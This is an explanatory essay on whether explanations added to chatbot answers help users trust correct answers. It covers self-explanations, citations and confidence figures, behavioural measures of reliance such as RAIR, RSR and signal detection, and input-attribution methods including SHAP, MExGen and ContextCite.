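# Explaining the answers of large language models: do added explanations help users trust the right ones?

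## What is added to a chatbot's answer, and what is it meant to do?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to continue text. They answer questions on almost any subject, and their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones, so a person who cannot check the facts has to decide on other grounds whether to believe an answer. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that develops ways of showing people why an AI system produced a given output, partly to help them judge when to accept it. With a chatbot, the explanation is usually extra material placed beside the answer.

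### One answer in five versions

The examples below answer a question used in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025): "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" The correct answer is no. The bare, justified and cited versions follow the paper's materials. The highlighted version, which assumes that the user gave the chatbot an article to read, is hypothetical, as is the confidence figure.

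| Version | What the user sees | What the addition offers |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | "No, not more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil." | Nothing beyond the answer |
| Written justification | The same sentence, then the figures: about 213 million people in Brazil, about 440 million on the continent, a share of roughly 48% | Reasons why the answer is true |
| Highlighted input | The same sentence, with a line about Brazil's population marked in the user's article | The part of the input that led the model to its answer |
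| Citations | The same sentence, with links to the CIA World Factbook and two statistics websites | Outside documents that support the answer |
| Confidence figure | The same sentence, followed by "95% confident" | An estimate of the chance that the answer is right |

The written justification gives the reader something to check, such as the division of 213 by 440. But the two population figures come from the same model as the answer, and if they are wrong, the arithmetic will still look fine. A justification that the model writes is a self-explanation. It is often also a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the output. Reasoning models also write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before their final answer. Users of commercial products seldom see the trace itself. According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*,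 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary of it.

Highlighting rests on attribution, a family of methods that score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Researchers also use the word "attribution" for citations, which causes a good deal of confusion. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, separate the two senses: a corroborative source supports a statement, while a contributive source caused the model to produce it. (In what follows, "attribution" means the contributive kind, and corroborative sources are simply citations.)

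The difference shows most clearly when the model makes a mistake. Suppose the user's article states that Brazil covers nearly half of the continent's land, and the model misreads this as a statement about population. A search for supporting sources may find nothing, because nothing in the article supports what the model wrote. An attribution method should mark the sentence about land, since that is what the model used. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, give this kind of misreading as a main reason for wanting contributive scores. They add that if the model drew on its training and ignored the article, a good method should mark nothing. They consider a highlight correct if removing the marked passage would substantially change the probability of the response. A highlight can meet this causal criterion even when the answer is false, for instance when the model repeats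 an error in the article.

Citations direct the reader to evidence that exists independently of the model, which no self-explanation can do. They still leave work for the reader, who in the Brazil example has to follow three links to population figures, find the right ones and compare them. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021), which sorts the kinds of explanation that people write for language data, argues that evidence alone does not explain, because it doesn't show how it leads to the conclusion.

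A confidence figure is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, given without reasons. The label "95% confident" is informative if about 95 of every 100 answers with that label are right, but even then the reader can't tell from it which answers are wrong.

### Two meanings of combining explainable AI with LLMs

Researchers describe two different projects as combining explainable AI with LLMs, and surveys such as Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, cover both. One applies explanation methods to an LLM's output, as in the five versions above, and the user has to judge the LLM's answer.

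In the other project, the LLM explains the predictions of a different model. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) uses the example of a spam filter. After the filter classifies an email as spam, a method called SHAP divides that prediction among the email's features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. The resulting numbers might show that the word "free" pushed the prediction towards spam. Few email users want a list of numbers, so an LLM turns it into a sentence or two, or answers questions about it in a chat. This kind of prose is called a narrative explanation. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework with a layer based on this idea, in which technical methods supply the explanation and an LLM puts it into plain language for people without expertise.

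The user's problem differs between the two projects. A person reading a narrative about a spam filter needs to know whether the filter is right, but the filter's prediction, the SHAP scores and the LLM's account of them can each be wrong. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an LLM can over-interpret the scores, leave some out, or invent causal claims that the scores do not support. A finding about one project therefore cannot be applied to the other without further evidence, even though both show users LLM-written explanations.

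### Why the answer is true, and why the model gave it

In everyday speech, comparing 213 million with 440 million explains the Brazil answer. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" in this sense, and they point out that such a text describes why the answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. The model might have learned the answer from many sentences stating that about half of South Americans are Brazilian, and done the division only when writing a justification. The justification would then be sound but would misdescribe where the answer came from.

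Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, make the distinction precise for classification tasks. They define three things a person can learn about for an input *X*: the true answer *f*(*X*), the model's answer *g*(*X*), and the model's error *z*(*X*), which equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. Someone deciding whether to accept an answer wants to know *z*, but most explanation methods draw only on *g*. Chen and colleagues derive from this that such explanations cannot improve a person's understanding of *z* unless the person brings some intuitions about the task. In the example of the misread article, a highlight on the sentence about land area exposes the mistake only to a reader who knows that land area and population are different things and that the question was about population. A written justification can help slightly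 more because it also makes statements about the world that a reader may be able to check, though this too depends on what the reader already knows.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that self-explanations should not be called explanations. SHAP scores come from examining the model's behavior. When a user asks an LLM to explain its last answer, however, the LLM generates more text by the same process, with no access to a record of how it computed the first answer. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it is outside the thing it is supposed to explain. The essay recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. That reply came from the same model, so it was not independent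 evidence that the cases existed.

Sarkar counts citations that a user can follow as true explanations, because they rest on an authority separate from the model. Worledge and colleagues disagree, writing that checking a fact against an outside document does little to show why the model generated it. The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation", since Sarkar cares most about helping the user decide, while Worledge and colleagues want an account of the model's behavior.

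Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They regard an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. If the judge mistakes a convincing but made-up rationale for the model's real one, the false rationale has legal consequences. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation short enough to read simplifies what the model did.

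Good decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights are unfaithful by design, because they have nothing to do with how the model works. Users would still make better decisions with them, because highlighted punctuation would reveal that an answer was wrong. A faithful explanation may also fail to help a chatbot user, since it can accurately describe the process that led a model to a false answer, and a reader who lacks the relevant knowledge may not notice the error.

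Herrewijnen and colleagues maintain that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but they also advise decision-makers to treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh, not as reports on the model's reasoning. For a person with a factual question, this advice seems more useful than the first claim, since the soundness of an argument does not depend on where it came from. The judge, or anyone auditing a model for bias, needs a faithful explanation because they are trying to establish where the output came from.

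### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers, distinguishes trust from reliance. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behavior, so a person relies on a chatbot by acting on its answer, whatever they say about trusting it. Trust influences reliance, but workload, time pressure and self-confidence do too, which makes a questionnaire about trust a poor substitute for observing what people do.

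People can rely on an automated system too much or too little. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. They also cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. With chatbots, overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

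Calibration in this sense can be coarse. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and a user believes each answer with 80% confidence. The user's trust matches the system's overall record, but the user lacks discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Lee and See describe a similar property, specificity, which is high when trust follows changes in the system's capability from one function or moment to the next.

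Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, one can alter the system's ability to do its job and see whether trust changes. They give the example of a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. The trust may happen to be deserved, since a well-funded developer may produce both a good interface and a good model. But the user would go on trusting the model if someone secretly made it worse and left the interface alone, so the trust was unwarranted. Fluent prose could have the same effect in a chatbot. The definition applies equally to distrust, and they consider helping people to distrust a model that cannot do the job as legitimate an aim of explainable AI as helping them to trust a good one.

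Another of their examples, which bears directly on single answers, is a model that chooses between two options and is right half the time. An explanation can make this model useful without changing its accuracy, by revealing that it is usually right on one recognizable type of case and usually wrong on another. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness requires users to have access to the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones.

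Much of the literature uses a looser definition of trust. The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as end users' willingness to adopt an AI system and believe its conclusions. Under that definition, an explanation that made people believe every answer, right or wrong, would count as a complete success.

### From opaque classifiers to models that explain unasked

The looser definition made more sense for the systems that explainable AI first served. These were typically narrow classifiers that read a scan or scored a loan application, for example, and returned a label or a number without reasons. Mumuni and Mumuni give the usual motivation for explaining such systems, which is that people hesitate to adopt a black box in medicine or finance and are more willing to do so when they understand its decisions. Palod and colleagues describe the older systems as reliable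 within their domain but opaque, so explanations had to win users' trust in a machine that did not communicate in their language. That description is generous, since narrow classifiers also made mistakes, but it reflects researchers' expectation that users would trust these systems too little.

LLMs answer in ordinary language and give reasons without being asked. An LLM asked whether a film review is positive may add that words such as "fantastic" and "memorable" decided the matter. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, connect this habit with training on human conversations to produce helpful responses. Kim and colleagues observe that LLMs rarely give an answer alone, and they think the likely cause is a human preference for longer responses. Developers commonly have people compare candidate responses, then train the model towards the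 kind those people prefer. If people favor detail, the model learns to provide it, but their preference doesn't guarantee that the detail is true or that it describes how the model reached its answer.

This changes what an added explanation has to improve on. With a loan classifier, the natural comparison was between a score alone and a score with an explanation. Many researchers still strip a chatbot's output down to a bare answer, because this isolates the effect of the supporting text. But in daily use people read the raw response, which usually already contains a persuasive justification. An experiment that compares a justification with a bare answer therefore measures the effect of something chatbots do by default. A gain over the bare answer does not show that highlights, citations or a confidence figure would help someone who is already reading the default response.

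The test of an addition is whether it helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones more reliably than the chatbot's plain response does. Getting people to accept more of the right answers is not enough, because a text that makes every answer more believable will do that too.

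## How can one tell whether trust is well placed?

To apply that test, researchers need to know whether each answer a person sees is right and what the person does with it. They have more often asked people how much they trust the system, but the replies don't provide either piece of information.

### What questionnaires miss

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used a typical questionnaire. At the end of their experiment, participants rated statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. The ratings give each person one score for the system as a whole, so someone who accepted every answer and someone who accepted only the right ones could both score 5.

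In the same experiment, people's behavior changed but their trust ratings barely did. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They first answered alone and then saw a text classifier's prediction, and half of them also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The average trust rating was 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them. But when people had started with the wrong answer and the classifier was right, they switched to the right answer in 38.9% of cases with highlights and 29.6% without, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

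People's stated trust in an AI partly predicts how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' scores on a scale of trust and intentions with how often they followed an AI's recommendation, and found a correlation of 0.425. The scale therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation between people in how often they followed the AI. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether people followed the right advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, noting that a person may express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

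Asking users whether an explanation was helpful can also mislead. Palod and colleagues asked this after each of a series of difficult science and mathematics problems. When participants called a reasoning trace helpful, they judged 87% of the answers to be correct, and 56% of their judgments were accurate. When they called it unhelpful, they judged only 36% of the answers to be correct, and 67% of their judgments were accurate. Most of the answers behind the unhelpful traces were wrong, so the comparison doesn't prove that finding a trace unhelpful improves judgment, but it does show that people can rate a trace as helpful and still judge the answers poorly. Confidence can mislead too. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), which reports an experiment on advice from GPT-4o, found that in some conditions people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to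 follow the advice than after a right one.

### Counting what people do

The simplest behavioral measure is the agreement fraction, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out its weakness, which is that it mixes people who followed the AI with people who would have given the same answer anyway. The switch fraction avoids this by counting how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. For numerical answers, researchers use a graded version:

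weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 600 beans, sees the advice "800" and settles on 700. The weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if they had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted it. All three measures show how much people rely on the AI, whether or not it is right, so an explanation that raises them may have done harm.

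To tell whether trust is well placed, researchers have to measure how often people accept the AI's right answers separately from how often they accept its wrong ones (overreliance). A stricter measure is error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person replaces with the right one. For a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer is the same as recovering from it. But a voter who rejects a chatbot's wrong date for a registration deadline may still not know the right one.

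*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the separate counts matter. Written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and participants corrected wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without. The paper therefore warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

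Palod and colleagues propose a measure that starts from the accepted answers. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

A user may care most about the chance that an answer they have just accepted is false. But this figure depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong, and people can keep it low by accepting very few answers.

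None of these counts shows whether the AI changed anyone's mind, because a person who accepts a right answer may have known it already. For this reason Schemmer and colleagues have people answer before they see the AI's advice, and keep only the cases in which one of the two is right and the other wrong:

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Person's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
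| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

They then calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ all cases with the person first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ all cases with the person first right and the AI wrong

Someone who always made the right choice would score 1, or 100%, on both RAIR and RSR. The 29.6% and 38.9% from the hotel-review experiment are RAIR values. RSR was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them, and the difference was not significant.

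Neither ratio means much without the other. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people decided on loan applications with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some received plain advice, and others used one of four interfaces that explained it. Average RAIR was 0.35 with plain advice and between 0.48 and 0.60 with the interfaces, although only the highest of these differed significantly from plain advice. RSR was 0.57 with plain advice and between 0.11 and 0.29 with the interfaces. The interfaces made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer, including when it was wrong. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups and stayed below the AI's.

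Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between a person who gives up a right answer because of the AI and one who would have been wrong anyway. They call only the first case overreliance, while the broader usage covers both. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took the narrower approach and ten the broader one. The narrower approach discards many decisions because it leaves out those where the person's first answer matched the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten datasets and found that the two answers differed in only about a third of cases.

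### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory is a statistical framework for studying how people separate signals from noise. Applied to a chatbot, it assumes that each answer leaves the reader with some impression of how sound it is. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the impressions overlap, and the reader accepts every answer above some threshold. An explanation can help by moving the impressions of right and wrong answers further apart. It can also lower the threshold or make all answers look equally more convincing, and either change leads the reader to accept more right and wrong answers alike.

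Two numbers describe these possibilities. If *H* is the share of right answers that people accept (the hit rate) and *F* is the share of wrong answers that they accept (the false-alarm rate), then

sensitivity: d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

response bias: c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.95) = 1.64. Sensitivity measures how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones, and is 0 if they accept both equally often. The value of c is negative if they tend to accept answers and positive if they tend to reject them.

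In an invented example, people who see no explanation accept 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. A decision counts as correct if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Response bias c | −0.42 | −1.24 |
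| Correct decisions per 100 if the AI is right 90% of the time | 77 | 87.5 |
| Correct decisions per 100 if the AI is right 50% of the time | 65 | 57.5 |
| False trust if the AI is right 90% of the time | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| False trust if the AI is right 50% of the time | 38% | 46% |

Without the explanation, people accept 72 of 90 right answers and reject 5 of 10 wrong ones, which gives the figure of 77 correct decisions per 100. With it, they accept 85.5 of the 90 and reject only 2 of the 10, for a total of 87.5. When half the answers are wrong, the same change in behavior reduces the number of correct decisions by 7.5 per 100. One experimenter could therefore report that the explanation improves decisions and another that it worsens them, and both would be right about their own setting. Sensitivity barely changes, from 0.84 to 0.80, so people have become more willing to accept answers but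 no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

When the AI is right two thirds of the time, people make 70 correct decisions per 100 with or without the explanation. With it, they reject far fewer right answers but accept far more wrong ones, and the two effects cancel out. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for signal detection because measures of accuracy and agreement can fail to show that a design has shifted people's threshold for accepting an answer.

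A lower threshold is not always a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold, for a checker whose job is to catch errors. The checker should reject a statement only if the evidence against it is at least β* times as likely to turn up with a false statement as with a true one, where

β* = (chance that a statement is true ÷ chance that it is false) × (stakes on true statements ÷ stakes on false ones)

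The stakes on a true statement are the benefit of accepting it plus the harm of wrongly rejecting it, and the stakes on a false one are the benefit of catching it plus the harm of missing it. If the stakes are equal and 90% of statements are true, the optimal threshold β* is 9, and the checker should demand strong evidence before rejecting a statement. If missed errors are so harmful that the stakes on false statements are nine times those on true ones, β* falls to 1. On this account, users over-rely on a model when their threshold for rejecting its statements is too high for the stakes.

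The formula also shows that a weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones helps little when the AI is usually right. In the example with 90% right answers and equal stakes, a person who accepted every answer without reading it would average 90 correct decisions per 100. A person with a d′ of 0.84 and the best possible threshold would average 90.03.

Signal detection can also change how we read published results. In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, people without highlights kept their own answer about 70% of the time whether the classifier was right or wrong. That looks more like a habit of sticking with their own answer than an ability to tell right advice from wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues took the group's RSR of 72% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. In a task with two options, RAIR is the hit rate for disagreements and 1 minus RSR is the false-alarm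 rate, so the group averages give a d′ of about 0.04 without highlights and 0.23 with them. Highlights may have slightly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, which was close to zero without them.

Such calculations are rough because averages hide differences between people. Calculating d′ for each person is difficult when each sees only a few wrong answers, because someone may accept all or none of them, and a rate of 0 or 100% makes z infinite. A common correction is to add half a case to each count, but showing each person many answers works better.

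### Doing better than either alone

Schemmer and colleagues also set an absolute standard, which they call complementary team performance. A person with AI advice meets it only if the two together are more accurate than the person alone and also more accurate than the AI alone:

accuracy together > the higher of (person's accuracy, AI's accuracy)

An explanation can improve decisions and still fall short of this standard, leaving people less accurate than if they had accepted everything the AI recommended. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people difficult logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. Participants were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% after AI advice that was right half the time, so they would have done better still by always following it. If they had chosen the right answer whenever they or the AI had it, their accuracy would have reached 62.1%, since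 in the remaining cases both were wrong.

Berger and colleagues give a formula for how often a person with advice is right in a task with two options. It treats the errors of the two as independent and assumes that people never change an answer the AI agrees with. If *p* is the person's accuracy alone and *a* the AI's accuracy,

accuracy together = *pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*aH*

The first term covers cases where both are right, the second covers cases where the person rightly resists the AI, and the third covers cases where the person rightly gives way. *H* and *F* refer only to disagreements. Across their ten datasets, which range from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes, people adopted correct opposing advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong opposing advice 80% of the time. At those rates, a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the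 time would together be right about 75% of the time. To beat the AI without getting worse at resisting its errors, the person would have to adopt more than 53% of its correct opposing advice. People in these datasets followed the AI too rarely when they disagreed with it, so a more persuasive presentation could have raised accuracy without improving discrimination.

The standard also depends on which cases the experimenter selects. The hotel-review classifier was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that half of its predictions were wrong. People who saw highlights ended with 56.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% on their own and 50% for the classifier. On an ordinary mix of reviews, the classifier alone would have been far more accurate than they were.

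### Which error rate applies?

Bo and colleagues also made the AI wrong half the time, as did Palod and colleagues. Palod and colleagues explain that if an AI is nearly always right, people who accept every answer do well, and every kind of explanation appears to work. An experiment needs plenty of wrong answers to measure how people respond to them. But accuracy figures from such experiments do not apply to a chatbot that is usually right.

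Chatbots' error rates in everyday use vary widely. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots before the November 2026 US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. The error rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

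At the average error rate in this test, the explanation in the invented example would raise correct decisions from about 76 to 85 per 100. The gain would be larger at ChatGPT's rate, but there would be none at Claude's, because being right two thirds of the time is the break-even point. Other tests found higher error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study of four chatbots in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error, so even a long answer with a single error counted as faulty. Randall (2026) reported in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that major models failed to answer finance questions correctly in 57% of cases. If all of those failures were wrong answers, the same explanation would lower correct decisions from about 63 to 52 per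 100.

Researchers can report acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, so that readers can calculate the overall result for whatever error rate they face. This calculation is only approximate, because users may become more suspicious when a chatbot is wrong more often, which would change their acceptance rates.

### Incentives, checking and the order of events

Participants in an online experiment lose little by accepting a wrong answer, so researchers usually pay for accuracy. Palod and colleagues paid $3 plus $0.25 for each correct judgment. Bo and colleagues offered a bonus of up to $0.26, of which participants earned $0.07 on average. With such flat bonuses, participants lose the same amount whether they accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, whereas a voter who believes a false deadline may lose the chance to vote. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments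 they reviewed recruited laypeople or crowd workers, often for tasks unrelated to their knowledge.

Whether participants can check the answer matters at least as much. Palod and colleagues chose problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high school graduates, who could follow the explanations but mostly could not solve the problems. This isolates the effect of the text, because people who can work out the answer don't need an explanation. Bo and colleagues wanted tasks that an ordinary person could reason through, so they excluded questions of pure factual recall. They also reworded one question so that a search engine would not find the answer. Neither design shows what happens when users can look up the answer, as a voter unsure about a deadline could on the election office's website.

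Experiments also differ in when people see the AI's answer. It appears with the question in a one-stage design, while in a two-stage design people first give their own answer and may then revise it. RAIR, RSR and the switch fraction all require two stages. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used two or more stages, at least in part. Bo and colleagues prefer the two-stage design because participants who see the advice at once have less reason to engage with the question, which can make overreliance artificially high. Their objection is fair for studying a student who tries a problem before asking ChatGPT, but the one-stage figure may be more realistic for the many people who ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own. Two-stage designs could also make overreliance look too low, since people may defend an answer they have already given. Berger and colleagues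 found a strong tendency to stick with the first answer, whether or not the AI was right.

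## How do attribution methods explain generated text?

A classifier like the one in the hotel-review experiment outputs a number, such as the probability that a review is fake. An attribution method can delete a word from the review, run the classifier again and measure how much the number changes. A chatbot outputs a passage of text, so there is no obvious number to measure. The input may also be hundreds of sentences long, and every extra run of an LLM takes time and money. Attribution methods for LLMs differ mainly in how they deal with these problems.

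### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many copies of the input, deletes a random selection of words from each, and records the classifier's output for every copy. It then fits a linear regression to the results, usually giving more influence to copies closer to the original. Each word's attribution score is its weight in the regression, which estimates how much the word's presence raises or lowers the output.

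SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, is the method from the spam-filter example that divides an output by Shapley values. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the parts in the set *S* are present. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, give the Shapley value of part *i* among *N* parts as

φ(*i*) = (1/*N*) Σₖ Σ_S [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)] ÷ (number of sets of size *k* − 1)

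Here *k* runs from 1 to *N*, and *S* runs over every set of *k* − 1 other parts. The formula averages how much adding part *i* changes the output across all sets of a given size, then averages those results across all sizes. The parts' scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the full input and an empty one.

The exact calculation needs an output for every subset. Three parts have 8 subsets, but 20 parts have more than a million, so practical versions use only a sample or a restricted selection of them.

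Leave-one-out requires much less computation. It removes one part at a time and scores that part by how much the output falls, so *N* parts require only *N* + 1 runs.

### An example with three sentences

Suppose a user pastes three sentences from a county website into a chatbot and asks for the voter registration deadline. The chatbot answers "October 5". In this example, *v* is the probability that the model gives this answer when it sees only some of the sentences. The probabilities are invented.

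At first, sentence A gives the date of the election, B gives the registration deadline, and C gives the office's opening hours. The model answers "October 5" with 90% probability whenever B is present and 10% whenever it is absent. Leave-one-out gives B a score of 0.80 and the others 0. The Shapley values are the same because B adds 0.80 regardless of which other sentences are present.

Now suppose that C repeats the deadline in different words. The probability is 92% with both B and C, 90% with either one alone, and 10% with neither. Removing B lowers the probability by only two percentage points because C still supplies the deadline, and removing C has the same effect. Leave-one-out therefore gives each sentence a score of 0.02, although removing both lowers the probability by 82 percentage points.

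The Shapley calculation also looks at what B adds when C is missing:

| Sentences already present | Probability before adding B | Probability after adding B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| A and C | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The average change from adding B is 0.80 when no other sentence is present, 0.41 when one is, and 0.02 when two are. B's Shapley value is the mean of these three figures, 0.41. C's is also 0.41, so the two sentences get equal credit.

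Finally, if sentence B in the first version of the page is out of date and the real deadline is September 28, the model still answers "October 5". Every probability is the same as before, and B again scores 0.80. The attribution is faithful, since B did produce the answer, but the answer is wrong. A reader who checks the answer against the highlighted sentence will find that they match. A careful reader can notice when a model's answer misreads its source, but only information from outside the page would reveal this error.

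### MExGen: turning text into a number

The example works only if one can look up the probability of an answer, which is impossible with many commercial models. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a framework that also works without this probability. Its first component is a scalarizer, a function that turns the model's output into a number.

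If the probabilities are available, the scalarizer takes the original response and calculates how probable the model finds it after part of the input has gone:

score = (1/ℓ) Σ log *p*(token *t* of the response, given the earlier tokens and the altered input)

Tokens are the words or word fragments that an LLM reads and writes, and ℓ is the number of tokens in the response. If only text is available, MExGen has the model respond to the altered input and measures how similar the new response is to the original response. One scalarizer compares the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Another, BERTScore, matches the two texts token by token.

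Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate this with a short biography of Beyoncé and the question of where she was born. The original response is "She was born and raised in Houston". When MExGen removes the passage about Houston, the response changes to a statement that the answer is not in the context, and the similarity score falls from 1.0 to 0.01. When it removes only "and raised", the response changes to "She was born in Houston", and the score falls to 0.4. This shorter response answers the question as well as the original, so a part of the input can get a high attribution score for its effect on the wording alone.

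MExGen's second component reduces the number of runs by scoring paragraphs or sentences first, then splitting only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. In an article of 20 sentences with 15 words each, leave-one-out on every word would take 301 runs. Scoring the sentences first takes 21 runs. Splitting the top two leaves 18 sentences and 30 words, which take another 48 runs to score, for a total of 69. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the same procedure to three chat models, splitting only the top sentence into words.

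At each level, MExGen uses leave-one-out, C-LIME or L-SHAP, three algorithms whose computation grows in proportion to the number of units. C-LIME is a version of LIME that makes about five or ten altered copies per unit, whereas LIME by default makes thousands whatever the length of the text. C-LIME also removes only a few units at a time, so the copies stay close to the original. L-SHAP calculates a unit's Shapley value from its immediate neighborhood.

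That shortcut can miss interactions between units that are far apart. In an earlier version of the work, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) set the neighborhood to two units on either side. In the voter example, B and C are next to each other, so L-SHAP would remove them together and detect that both matter. If they were ten sentences apart, it would never remove both at once, and each would score near zero, as with leave-one-out.

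### ContextCite: a linear model of the response

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many sentences at once. It works in four steps:

1. Split the context into sentences and draw random subsets, so that each sentence has an even chance of being present.
2. For each subset, calculate *p*, the probability that the model would write its original response from those sentences alone.
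3. Convert *p* into log-odds, log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)].
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present:

log-odds ≈ *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if absent, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's attribution score. Log-odds are better suited than probabilities to being predicted by adding up effects, because they can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. A user can also select one statement in a long response and have ContextCite explain only that statement.

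The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits the task because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. LASSO also needs few runs. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, they used 32 random subsets to score 98 context sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and removing both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects.

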